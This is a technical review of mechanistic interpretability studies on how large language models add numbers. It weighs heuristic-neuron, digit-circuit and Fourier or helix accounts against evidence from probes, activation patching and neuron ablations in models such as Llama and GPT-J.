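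They used three-digit additions with no carries. For each neuron in the middle and late layers, they measured how well its activation distinguishes between the single-digit additions at one digit position. A neuron that has similar activations for 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 may belong to the units circuit, because all three problems have 7 + 1 in the units place. Neurons that scored above a chosen threshold became candidates for that position's circuit.

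The researchers then moved the activations of one circuit from one problem to another. Take 123 + 456 = 579 as the original problem and 123 + 562 = 685 as the source of the new activations. If the circuits are independent, replacing the units circuit should change the answer to 575, replacing the tens circuit should give 589, and replacing the hundreds circuit should give 679. The table shows how much the probability of the expected answer rose, in percentage points, with the share of problems in which it replaced the original answer in brackets:

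| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 31 (51%) | 23 (33%) | 46 (68.5%) |
| Llama 3-70B | 23 (24%) | 18 (15%) | 30 (33.5%) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28 (44%) | 43 (54%) | 37 (51.5%) |

In every case, the expected answer gained more than any other combination of digits from the two results. This is good evidence that the model can change one digit of the answer without changing the rest.

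The separation is far from perfect, though. When the researchers replaced the units circuit in Llama 3-8B, the probability of the original answer fell by 79 points. Of these, 31 went to the expected answer, 11 to the answer with both the tens and the units from the other problem, and about 30 to numbers that aren't a mixture of the two results. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because they come from the threshold that worked best for each circuit. The circuits are also very large. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer of Llama 3-8B belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues kept about 1.5%.

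Baeumel and colleagues took the units circuit from 347 + 415 = 762, in which 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units circuit also transmitted the carry, the answer should have changed to 582. Instead, the probability of 572 rose most. They found the same pattern for a carry from the tens to the hundreds. The model must therefore handle carries somewhere else, though the study doesn't identify where. An estimate of the whole sum, like the one in Haiku, could handle them.

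Digit circuits are also hard to distinguish from estimates of size. One neuron in the hundreds circuit responds to results from 900 to 999, so one could call it a neuron for the hundreds digit 9 or a neuron for a range of sizes. From a small set of such examples, Baeumel and colleagues suggest that heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits.

The researchers also tested Gemma 2 9B, which writes its answers one digit at a time. When it was about to write the hundreds digit, most of its neurons in the later layers were sensitive to the hundreds and none to the units. A tens circuit appeared for a few layers and then shrank, perhaps because it was used to check for a carry.

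### Digits in the numbers themselves

A model that computes digits separately might also represent the operands digit by digit. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this on Llama 3-8B, which reads 375 as one token, and on Mistral 7B, which reads it as three. For each digit position, they trained a probe to find a circle on which the digits 0 to 9 lie in order. They used 1,800 of the numbers up to 2,000 to train the probes and the other 200 to test them.

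On average across layers 3 and up, the probes recovered every digit of a new number 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral. With numbers written in other bases, accuracy was around 70% for base 5 and no more than 16% for the rest. A probe designed to read the whole number from one large circle was right less than 1% of the time.

The model could still represent size despite that last failure, since neighbouring numbers on so large a circle are only 0.18 degrees apart. In fact, when Levy and Geva plotted the vectors in an early layer of Llama along their two main directions, the numbers lay in order of size along two half-circles.

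The researchers also changed the digits inside Llama. In "375 + 0 =", they moved the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% of the time when they changed the tens digit, and 15% when they changed the units or hundreds digit. Chance would give 0.1%, so the circles do affect the output. About half of the answers came close, for example with the changed digit off by one. The low exact rate suggests that the model also has other information about the number, and Levy and Geva acknowledge that there may be several redundant representations.

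The mistakes that models make prompted the interest in digits. On 5,000 sums of seven numbers, most of Llama's errors were multiples of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, often not the last. OpenAI's GPT-4o needs longer sums before it makes many errors, but when it added 15 numbers, its errors were also usually multiples of 10.

Forgotten carries could again explain some of these errors, but comparing two numbers involves no carrying. Levy and Geva asked Llama which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differ in one digit, such as 121 and 171. The model was wrong in 6% of cases when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it compared only overall size, it should have made the fewest errors when the hundreds differed, because those numbers are at least 100 apart.

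### The order of events in the layers

Parallel pathways should produce their results at about the same depth in the network, while the schoolbook method has to finish the units before it can complete the tens. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on every layer of Llama 3 8B Instruct to find the layers at which different kinds of information become readable at the end of the prompt.

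By layer 14, a probe could detect the form of the problem, such as whether the larger number comes first. Information about carries and the sum then emerged together, and probes could read it almost perfectly by layer 19. Probes for the individual digits of the sum reached high, stable accuracy only after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct answer first became the top candidate between layers 23 and 31.

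Yan compares this sequence to the way people calculate step by step, but the carries fit that comparison poorly. Carries from the units, tens and hundreds all became readable at about the same depth, with no sign that the model worked from right to left. This is closer to what the parallel account predicts.

The apparent gap between the layers where the sum and its digits become readable is less informative. The probe for the sum had to choose between ten neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509, which differ only in the last digit, so its success shows that the last digit is readable by layer 19. The digit probes may have succeeded later because they had less training data, with 1,000 problems in total compared with 400 for each possible sum. Yan also acknowledges that the study is only correlational.

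### What the rival accounts can claim

Much of this evidence fits the bag-of-heuristics account. A table entry responds to a simple pattern in the operands, and a feature for sums near 92 works like a heuristic for a range of results. Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree with those of Nikankin and colleagues. But the features in Haiku are more organised than "bag" suggests. They form pathways with different jobs, and the output of each step feeds the next. A table with an entry for every pair of last digits would also always give the correct last digit, even though each entry looks like a memorised rule.

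Supporters of the trigonometric account can point out that a feature for sums that end in 5 has period 10. The neurons for odd sums and for multiples of 5 have periods 2 and 5, so Llama's remainders match three of the four periods in GPT-J's helix. The probes for the tens digit might be detecting the fourth period, which is 100. On a circle with that period, the numbers from 70 to 79 lie on one arc and the numbers from 80 to 89 lie on the next, so a probe could find the tens digit there even if the model never separated it from the units digit.

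The two accounts disagree about how the model combines the last digits. The Clock algorithm applies one formula to every pair, while a lookup table has separate entries for different pairs. The lookup table features found in Haiku seem to support the heuristics account, but the transcoder may have helped to create them. It is trained to use few features at once, so it could split a smooth computation into separate pieces. Ameisen and colleagues attribute the features to the architectures of both the transcoder and the model.

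## Whether the two accounts describe the same neurons

A neuron that is most active when a sum ends in 5 is a heuristic neuron in one account and part of a wave with period 10 in the other. If most of the important neurons fit both descriptions, the disagreement is largely about vocabulary. Nikankin and colleagues partly support this view, since they expect many heuristics to depend on Fourier features. But their study and that of Kantamneni and Tegmark together can't settle the question, because the teams used different models and problems and measured the neurons at different points.

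### What each study measured

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3-8B | GPT-J |
| Operands | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Prompt | Only the problem | The problem after an instruction to output only a number |
| Important neurons | 200 in each of 16 layers | 4,587 across the network |
| Quantity described | Activation, after the nonlinear function | Preactivation, before it |
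| Form of description | One or more rules from a list | One formula with 27 adjustable numbers |

The operand range matters even for GPT-J, which both teams studied. Its representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and both operands are below 100 in only 10,000 of the 90,601 pairs in Nikankin's range of 0 to 300. GPT-J got 23% of the additions in that range right, or about 20,000 after excluding sums too large for a single token. So at least half of those correct additions include a three-digit number, while none of Kantamneni's do.

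The range of operands also changes what a neuron seems to detect. Suppose a neuron's activation follows a wave with period 100 in the first operand and peaks at 25. With operands up to 99, its heat map has one broad band, and the neuron seems to detect small numbers. With operands up to 300, the map has bands around 25, 125 and 225, and the neuron seems to detect certain tens digits.

### Turning waves into rules

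The difference between preactivations and activations can also make one neuron look like two. Suppose that a neuron's preactivation for a sum $s$ is

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right) - 0.5$$

and that the nonlinear function simply sets negative values to zero:

| Last digit of the sum | Preactivation | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 or 6 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 or 7 | −0.19 | 0 |
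| 2 or 8 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 1 or 9 | −1.31 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.50 | 0 |

The preactivation is a smooth wave, while the activation looks like a rule for sums that end in 4, 5 or 6. With 0.9 in place of 0.5, the neuron would be active only for sums that end in 5.

Nikankin's classification doesn't need the cut-off, because it uses only the problems for which a neuron has its highest values. A neuron with this wave has its highest values on sums that end in 5, so it would match the rule "the result ends in 5" perfectly, provided that its output vector favours the same answers. The label doesn't describe the shape of the neuron's response away from the peak.

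Several of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues give as examples have a simple translation into the terms of Kantamneni's formula, where $a$ and $b$ are the operands:

| Neuron in Llama 3-8B | Heuristic labels for addition | Possible terms in the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, neuron 1463 | Each operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 | Waves with T = 5 in $a$ and in $b$, both peaking at 2 |
| Layer 16, neuron 10226 | The operands are small | Straight lines that fall as $a$ and $b$ grow |
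| Layer 31, neuron 2919 | The result has 6 in the tens place, or ends in 64 | A wave with T = 100 in $a+b$, peaking at 64 |

The last neuron gives the strongest hint that the two accounts describe the same neurons. The ten number tokens it promotes most all end in 63 or 64, including 63, 163, 164, 364 and 963. A wave with period 100 and a peak at 64 would get both of the listed labels. The highest tenth of its values would cover sums ending in 60 to 68, which are nearly all the sums with 6 in the tens place, and the highest hundredth would cover sums ending in 64.

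These translations are inferences from the labels and the promoted tokens. Neither team fitted the formula to these neurons, and many other shapes would get the same labels.

### Turning rules into waves

The translation also works in the opposite direction. Let $f(n)$ be 1 when $n$ ends in 5 and 0 otherwise, and write $m$ for $n-5$. Then, for every whole number,

$$f(n)=\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{5}\left[\cos\frac{2\pi m}{10}+\cos\frac{2\pi m}{5}+\cos\frac{2\pi m}{10/3}+\cos\frac{2\pi m}{5/2}\right]+\frac{1}{10}\cos\frac{2\pi m}{2}$$

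An exact rule for the last digit is therefore a constant plus five waves, with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. GPT-J's helix includes the periods 10, 5 and 2, and Zhou and colleagues also found the period 2.5 in GPT-2-XL. If we keep only the constant and the three waves in GPT-J's helix, numbers ending in 5 score 0.6 and all others score about 0.22 or less. A neuron with a threshold between those values would reproduce the exact rule.

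A rule for a range needs waves with longer periods. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 is still at 59% of its height at 150 and 180, so a threshold at that level would easily pick out the range between them. But it would also pick out 50 to 80 and 250 to 280. A wave with period 600 has only one peak among the sums from 0 to 600, but it is still at 98.8% of its height at 150 and 180, so a neuron that relied on it alone would need an extremely precise threshold. Combining medium and long waves would be more practical, just as combining the small circles with the large ones helps to separate neighbouring answers.

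### Building the sum and reading it out

If the two accounts describe the same neurons, indirect heuristics should belong to the stage in GPT-J that builds the sum, and direct heuristics, which promote plausible answers, should belong to the stage that turns the sum into logits.

The examples from Llama 3-8B are consistent with this. Nikankin and colleagues show sixteen labelled neurons, four chosen at random for each operation. The five with labels only for operands are all in layer 16 or 17. Most of those with labels for the result are in layer 24 or later, although one is in layer 16. In GPT-J, the formulas that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted change in the same order, from terms in $a$ and $b$ to terms in $a+b$.

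This is weak evidence, because almost any method of adding would use the operands before it produced a result. Sixteen neurons are also a small sample, and neither study tests the correspondence. A stronger test would need to examine the neurons that turn two operands into a sum, which neither study isolated.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht and colleagues come closest to such a test. They worked on Llama 3.1-8B, which is closely related to Nikankin's main model and is the model where Kantamneni's helix for the sum fit least well.

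They used distributed alignment search to find where the model adds. This technique trains a small set of directions in the residual stream until copying only those directions from one prompt to another changes the answer in a predictable way. For example, copying the directions for the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a different addition should make the model answer 14. After the MLP of layer 18, copying sixteen directions at the last token produced the expected answer in 96.6% of the tests.

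Feucht and colleagues chose their 28 neurons by how strongly each neuron in that MLP writes to these directions. If $d$ is a neuron's output vector and the columns of $R$ are the sixteen directions, its score is

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} d\rVert}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

A vector that lies entirely within the sixteen directions scores 1, while a random one would score about 0.06. The 28 neurons scored above 0.4, a cut-off the researchers chose by eye.

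The score doesn't involve a neuron's activity, so it could have selected neurons with any pattern of activity. This makes it more striking that the 28 neurons fall into six groups by period, with periods from 2 to 100. The output vectors of different groups are at right angles, so one group can move the sum on its own circle without moving it on the others.

The researchers then intervened on the neurons in addition and in three related tasks, which ask for a weekday, month or hour after a given number of steps. The offsets in the table go once around the week, year or day:

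| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Their signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

Reversing the signs does more damage than setting the activations to zero. This makes sense if the activations are waves that swing between positive and negative values, because a reversed wave gives later layers wrong information rather than none. The 28 neurons alone do worst on sums of two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect their cut-off left out some neurons with long periods.

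These results show that, in the layer where Llama's sum first appears, a few neurons do most of the computation and fall into clear groups by period. That favours the description in waves. But the experiment left the other layers intact in every row of the table, so it doesn't explain how later neurons turn the sum into a token. The neurons in Nikankin and colleagues' study come from every layer from 16 on, and many of them probably belong to that later stage. Feucht and colleagues also don't report which heuristic labels their 28 neurons would get, or how many are among the 200 that Nikankin and colleagues kept in layer 18 of Llama 3-8B.

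### How a neuron multiplies two numbers

Llama's neurons are well suited to combining operands because each computes a product. For a residual stream $h$, a neuron's activation is

$$n(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's gate weights and up weights. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

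In some neurons, the gate weights respond mainly to one number and the up weights to the other. Feucht and colleagues call these split neurons. Neuron 8887, for example, belongs to the group with period 5. In questions about the time, its gate value is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00. Its up value is high when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 or 11. The product of the two values is large when both conditions hold, as for six hours after 15:00.

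One can read this neuron as a rule with two conditions, much like an entry in the addition table that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One can also read it as a product of two waves. If we leave out the phases and write $w$ for $2\pi/5$, the product is

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a-b))$$

The first term is the wave for the sum, which the model needs. The second depends on the difference between the operands, and neurons with other phases could cancel it. This reading is idealised because SiLU distorts the first wave. Feucht and colleagues suggest only that splitting helps the model use multiplication to combine information about the two numbers.

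By their criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons are split in the task with hours. The others are mixed, which means that both sets of weights respond to both numbers. In ordinary addition, all 28 are mixed, and the operands are also harder to separate. Just before the MLP of layer 18, exchanging the directions for a single operand gave the expected answer in only 62% to 64% of additions, compared with at least 93% of questions in the other tasks. A description with one condition for each number therefore fits questions about time better than additions such as "18 + 4 =".

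### Arrows and votes

To show how the neurons work together, Feucht and colleagues used the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. They drew each neuron's output vector as an arrow in the plane of its circle. The activation sets the arrow's length, and a negative activation reverses its direction. The arrows in each group add up to one that points roughly to the position of 22:

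| Period | Remainder of 22 | Correct angle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° |
| 10 | 2 | 72° |
| 20 | 2 | 36° |

The neurons for periods 50 and 100 are almost inactive on this question.

No single arrow has to point to the right place. Suppose that the group for period 5 had only two active neurons, one pointing to remainder 1 and the other, with equal strength, to remainder 3. Their arrows would add up to one that points to remainder 2. We can also treat each arrow as a set of votes and score every remainder by the cosine of its angle from the arrow:

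| Remainder | Votes from the neuron at 1 | Votes from the neuron at 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

Remainder 2 gets the highest total, although each neuron gives a larger vote to some other remainder. The totals are the same whether we add the arrows and then score the remainders, or score the remainders against each arrow and then add the votes. For this step, adding small votes in any order and scoring remainders from a point on a circle are the same calculation.

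Goodfire compares the whole mechanism to a residue number system, which represents a number by a set of remainders. For 6 + 8, the model adds separately on each circle, which gives remainders of 0 for division by 2, 4 for division by 5, and 4 for division by 10. All three also appear among Nikankin's heuristics: the result is even, leaves 4 when divided by 5, and ends in 4. The word "bag" leaves out how well the neurons fit together. Those in each group write to the same plane at different angles, so their contributions add up to a position that no single neuron has to represent.

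The two neurons with period 2 are less regular than a formula would suggest. Neuron 10297 is active when one operand is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. Neuron 1712 is active only when both operands are even, and its activation is always negative. Their output vectors point in almost the same direction within the space of the sum, so the negative sign gives the neurons opposite effects. A wave in $a+b$ would treat two odd numbers like two even ones, since both sums are even. Neuron 1712 distinguishes these cases, so it looks more like a rule about the operands than a term in a trigonometric formula.

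Negative activations also complicate Nikankin's labels for direct heuristics, which depend on a neuron's activation times its effect on the correct answer's logit. Imagine a neuron with period 10 whose activation and output are both waves that peak at 5 and are most negative at 0. For a sum that ends in 0, a negative activation times a negative effect gives a positive contribution, so the neuron helps with these sums too. Its total contribution follows

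$$\cos^2\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{10}\right)=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\cos\left(\frac{2\pi(s-5)}{5}\right)$$

which has period 5. The procedure would label the neuron "the result is a multiple of 5", although its activity has period 10. A neuron that swung the same way with period 2 would help every answer equally and get no label for even or odd results at all. Whether real neurons are symmetrical enough for this to matter is unknown, but it is a reason not to read a neuron's period directly from its label.

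### Months, weekdays and hours

The same 28 neurons also help Llama answer "What month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. For each kind of question, Feucht and colleagues repeated the search for neurons that write to the directions for the answer. They found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were already among the 28 for addition, except one from the hours task. The neurons with period 100 matter only for addition, the one task with sums above 100.

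To confirm that the tasks share a representation, the researchers copied the sum from one kind of prompt into another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. In layer 18, these transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention.

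The researchers also copied in the other direction. When they copied the sum from the question about August into an addition prompt, the model answered 14 or 114. Across all the questions about months, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also led to different numbers. So the model has an ordinary sum at this point and hasn't yet reduced it to a position in the year.

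We would expect the extra 100 from the circles. All six periods divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that representing hundreds is unnecessary when the model works with months, because the sums are always small.

Llama arranges the months in a circle, with period 12, at the token for the starting month. But the researchers couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had combined the numbers. The weekday results are less clear, because transfers between weekdays and addition make sense only if Monday counts as 5, and the researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

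The neurons with heuristic labels are similarly shared across prompt formats. Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama 3-8B solved as Python code or word problems but got wrong as bare arithmetic expressions. They copied the activations of neurons shared by all three formats from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Because the successful run had the same operands and the right result, the copied activations may have corrected the errors just by supplying the answer. Still, both teams found neurons that serve several kinds of prompt, which is what we would expect if they were studying the same mechanism.

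### Where the descriptions come apart

The helix, as Kantamneni and Tegmark define it, can't describe some heuristic neurons, such as Nikankin's neuron for subtraction results between 150 and 180. In the helix form, the neuron's preactivation would be a sum of waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line. The waves all repeat every 100 numbers, so they have the same values at 65, 165 and 265, and only the line can differ. The line's value at 165 is halfway between its values at 65 and 265, so the preactivation at one of those two results must be at least as high as at 165. A neuron of this form therefore can't be active at 165 and inactive at both 65 and 265, as a neuron for results between 150 and 180 should be.

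Kantamneni and Tegmark could not have run into this problem, because sums from 0 to 198 never include three numbers spaced 100 apart. A model could also avoid it by adding waves with longer periods for larger numbers, and some late neurons in GPT-J already promote answers in a pattern with period 200. Llama's neurons can avoid it another way, by multiplying a value that rises with the result by one that falls, which gives a product that is largest somewhere in the middle. The range neurons are therefore good evidence that the four-period helix is incomplete beyond 100, but weaker evidence against waves in general.

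Rules about remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 are harder to reconcile with the helix. Nikankin and colleagues excluded 12, 14 and everything from 16 up from their list of divisors because no neuron matched them, which suggests that some neurons did match the divisors they kept. These labels can't be misdescriptions of helix waves, because a neuron that depends only on the last digit would score about one third on a rule about division by 3, no better than a neuron with no pattern.

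The clearest example is neuron 9988 in layer 30, which is labeled for multiples of 13 in both operands and in the result of multiplication. The ten tokens it promotes most, including 364, 585 and 936, are all multiples of 13. Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 cannot pick out multiples of 13, because they have the same value at 13 and at 113, which is not a multiple of 13.

It is less clear that such neurons matter for addition. Naganna and colleagues counted the labels of the shared neurons in Llama 3-8B for bare additions. Of the labels for the result, 808 were digit patterns, 596 were remainders and 387 were ranges. Digit patterns and remainders are the types most likely to be periodic, so their large share fits the helix fairly well. But the count doesn't separate remainders after division by 2 or 5, which the helix can supply, from those after division by 3 or 7. Arora and colleagues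 searched a related Llama model for neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 and found none, so the two accounts may conflict mainly over multiplication.

Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama have different activation patterns from those in GPT-J, which is one reason they suspect that Llama also uses other methods to add. Part of this difference may come from comparing preactivations for numbers below 100 with activations for numbers up to 300. But Feucht's results also support the suspicion, because Llama's neurons use two periods that are missing from GPT-J's helix and combine the operands through products that GPT-J's simpler neurons can't compute directly.

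*Convergent Evolution* shows that models can arrive at similar representations of numbers and still differ fundamentally in how they are organised, so a match between the heuristic and wave descriptions in one model might not hold in another. The most direct test would be to describe the same neurons both ways, which none of these studies does. GPT-J with operands below 100 would be a good place to start, because its 4,587 most important neurons already have wave formulas and lack only heuristic labels.

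## Whether periodic structure shows a trigonometric computation

The trigonometric account makes three claims: that number vectors contain periodic patterns, that the model uses those patterns to add, and that it combines them by the angle-addition identities of the Clock algorithm. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a number's vector can contain a pattern with period 10 that no later layer uses, and a layer that does use the pattern can look up the sum's last digit in a table without adding any angles. The evidence is strong for the patterns, fairly strong for their use and limited for the identities.

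### Peaks without readable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Deqing Fu and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the number embeddings of many models and found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every trained model they examined. The models included transformers from GPT-2 to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, and non-transformer language models such as Mamba. Even GloVe and FastText, older methods that assign a fixed vector to each word, produced the same peaks.

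The researchers then counted how often each number occurs in a body of training text, without using a model. The counts have the same peaks, presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. A peak at period 10 may therefore reflect only that numbers like 250 are more common than numbers like 247.

To find out whether a model's embeddings contain more than this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to read a number's remainder after division by T. They scored each probe with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

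$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

A probe that guesses scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100%. The researchers trained several networks of roughly similar size on the same 10 billion tokens of web text and compared them with the raw counts:

| Source of the number vectors | Kappa at period 2 | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | 95% | 78% |
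| LSTM, an older recurrent network | Near chance | Near chance |
| Frequency of each number in the text | Near chance | Near chance |

A kappa of 85% at period 10 means that the probe predicted the last digit correctly about 87% of the time. The LSTM's embeddings had an even stronger period-10 component than the transformer's, but the probe did barely better than guessing on them.

### How a peak can mislead

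A theorem in the paper explains how this can happen, and its proof uses a simple example. Write each number as $n = r + Tm$, where $r$ is the remainder and $m$ counts the complete periods below $n$. With T = 10, the number 347 has $r=7$ and $m=34$. Now represent each number by a single value instead of a long vector:

$$e(n) = Ar + Bm$$

With A = 5, a small B and a large B give very different arrangements:

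| Number | Value with B = 0.03 | Value with B = 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 14 | 20.03 | 51 |
| 24 | 20.06 | 82 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 15 | 25.03 | 56 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 31 |

When B is 0.03, all the numbers below 1,000 that end in 4 lie between 20 and 23, and those that end in 5 lie between 25 and 28, so a linear probe can separate the ten groups of numbers that share a last digit perfectly. When B is 31, the groups are mixed together along the whole line. A linear probe can only divide the line into ten stretches, one for each digit, and any long stretch contains all ten digits in nearly equal numbers. The best possible accuracy is about 11%, compared with 10% for guessing.

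The Fourier transform gives the same result at period 10 in both cases. For $N$ numbers, the total strength at period 10 and at the shorter waves that fit evenly into it is

$$\Phi_{10} = \frac{N A^2 (10^2-1)}{12}$$

The formula doesn't include B because this strength depends only on the average value for each last digit. The term $Bm$ has the same average for every digit, so it cancels when we compare the averages. But a probe has to classify individual numbers, and B determines how far each number lies from its group's average. According to the theorem, a linear probe can't recover remainders if the strength at period T is zero. However great the strength is, though, there is some arrangement of numbers in which the best linear probe barely beats guessing.

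The example exaggerates how deceptive a peak can be, because a large B also strengthens the neighbouring frequencies. By direct calculation, the strength at period 10 is $(10A/B)^2$ times that of its immediate neighbours. This ratio is about 2.8 million when B is 0.03 but only 2.6 when B is 31, so a careful researcher would notice that the peak had shrunk relative to its neighbours. The LSTM is a more convincing counterexample because its peaks are prominent. Its vectors for numbers with the same last digit differ enormously in some directions, which prevents the probe from detecting the pattern. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which let each layer add to a running total as in a transformer, kappa at period 10 rose to 39%.

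They conclude that inferring modular structure from peaks alone is unreliable, and cite Nanda and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues as examples. The warning about peaks is fair, but it describes those studies harshly, since both teams also removed frequencies and measured how much performance suffered.

Eight large pretrained models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, passed the probe test with kappa above 98% at periods 2, 5 and 10. Kappa was also 99.8% at period 3 in Llama 3-8B, but Arora and colleagues found no neuron in a closely related model that tracks a sum's remainder after division by 3. If that search missed nothing important, Llama's embeddings contain a readable periodic pattern that the model doesn't use for addition.

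### What the training text contributes

Fu and colleagues traced the readable remainders to their source by changing the training data. They trained the same transformer several times, each time removing some of the information that connects numbers to their surroundings:

| Training condition | Kappa at period 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4% |
| No more than 8 numbers can interact | 77.2% |
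| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8% |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with overall frequencies unchanged | Near chance |

The peaks remained in every condition, even the last, which preserves only how common each number is. The remainders became harder to read as the model lost information about which words and numbers occur together. For example, when the numbers come from other documents, their order is still realistic, but a sentence about a birthday might contain a price.

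These results weaken one argument for the trigonometric account, namely that finding circles in a model is a sign that it adds with angles. A transformer develops readable remainders simply by learning to predict ordinary text, so the circles might be a by-product of that training, and the model may or may not use them when it adds.

The remainders seem to be useful. When the researchers trained two of these transformers further on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers, the one that had seen the original text learned much faster than the one that had seen text whose numbers had been replaced with random ones. But random replacement removes almost everything a model could learn about numbers from their context, so something other than the remainders may explain the difference.

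### Why long numbers lead to circles

Training on arithmetic alone can also produce circles, depending on how the tokenizer splits the numbers. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to nine digits, using tokens of up to three digits. For example, to add 456,789 and 111,222, the network must produce 011 as the last token, which is 789 + 222 modulo 1,000. With either of two optimizers, the networks developed sharp peaks and almost perfectly readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10.

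The researchers also trained networks on sums no greater than 999, in which every number is a single token. Because these sums never wrap around, the training data are the same whether the rule is ordinary addition, addition modulo 1,000 or addition modulo 1,111, so nothing in training favors a particular period. Kappa stayed near chance. A probe that places embeddings on a circle identified the last digit 11% of the time, compared with 84% for a network trained on the longer numbers.

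With the AdamW optimizer, one network trained on short sums eventually learned to solve new ones, while another with different random starting weights never did. The successful network apparently learned to add without readable remainders in its embeddings, so such sums evidently don't force a network to use circles. Most of the evidence about language models comes from the same kind of problem, with single-token operands and answers. If a language model uses circles to solve these problems, it probably acquired the circles elsewhere, from ordinary text or from longer numbers.

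The periods also depend on the numeral system. In networks trained on six-digit additions in base 15, probes could perfectly read the remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. A remainder after division by 10 splits into remainders for 2 and 5, and one for 15 splits into remainders for 3 and 5, but 16 is a power of 2 and can't be split this way. This explanation fits the results, but the failure in base 16 is still surprising because the last digit shows whether a number is even, as it does in base 10, so the networks could have learned at least that distinction.

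### Whether the model uses the patterns

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) describes a suitable test of whether a network uses its periodic structure, applied to networks trained on modular addition and subtraction. The researchers recorded the MLP's activations at the equals sign for every pair of operands, then removed all the variation except five Fourier components. The network could still solve the task with only these components, and they were also necessary for solving it.

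Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching and ablation experiments come close to this standard for the operands in GPT-J, since the helix was nearly sufficient for addition and apparently necessary. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses periodic patterns in the operands, and it doesn't depend on peaks in a spectrum.

The evidence from Llama 3.1-8B is more mixed. Feucht and colleagues used their addition probes to change the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as ordinary sums. For example, "What month is four months after March?" has the sum 7, and moving the sum to 6 should turn the answer from July into June. For each period T, the researchers measured the distance $r_T$ of the current point from the centre of the circle and moved the point to

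$$\left(\alpha\, r_T\cos\frac{2\pi n'}{T},\ \alpha\, r_T\sin\frac{2\pi n'}{T}\right)$$

where $n'$ is the new sum. With α = 1, the point would keep its natural distance from the centre. The published experiments use α = 10.

On average, most of the probability then moved to the intended answers, even though the probes had never been trained on months, weekdays or hours. Later layers clearly respond to these directions. But a vector ten times the usual size is far outside the range the model normally produces, so the experiment doesn't show that the circles determine the answer at their natural size. The results also varied by prompt. Steering worked for most targets when the prompt asked for seven months after January but largely failed when it asked for three.

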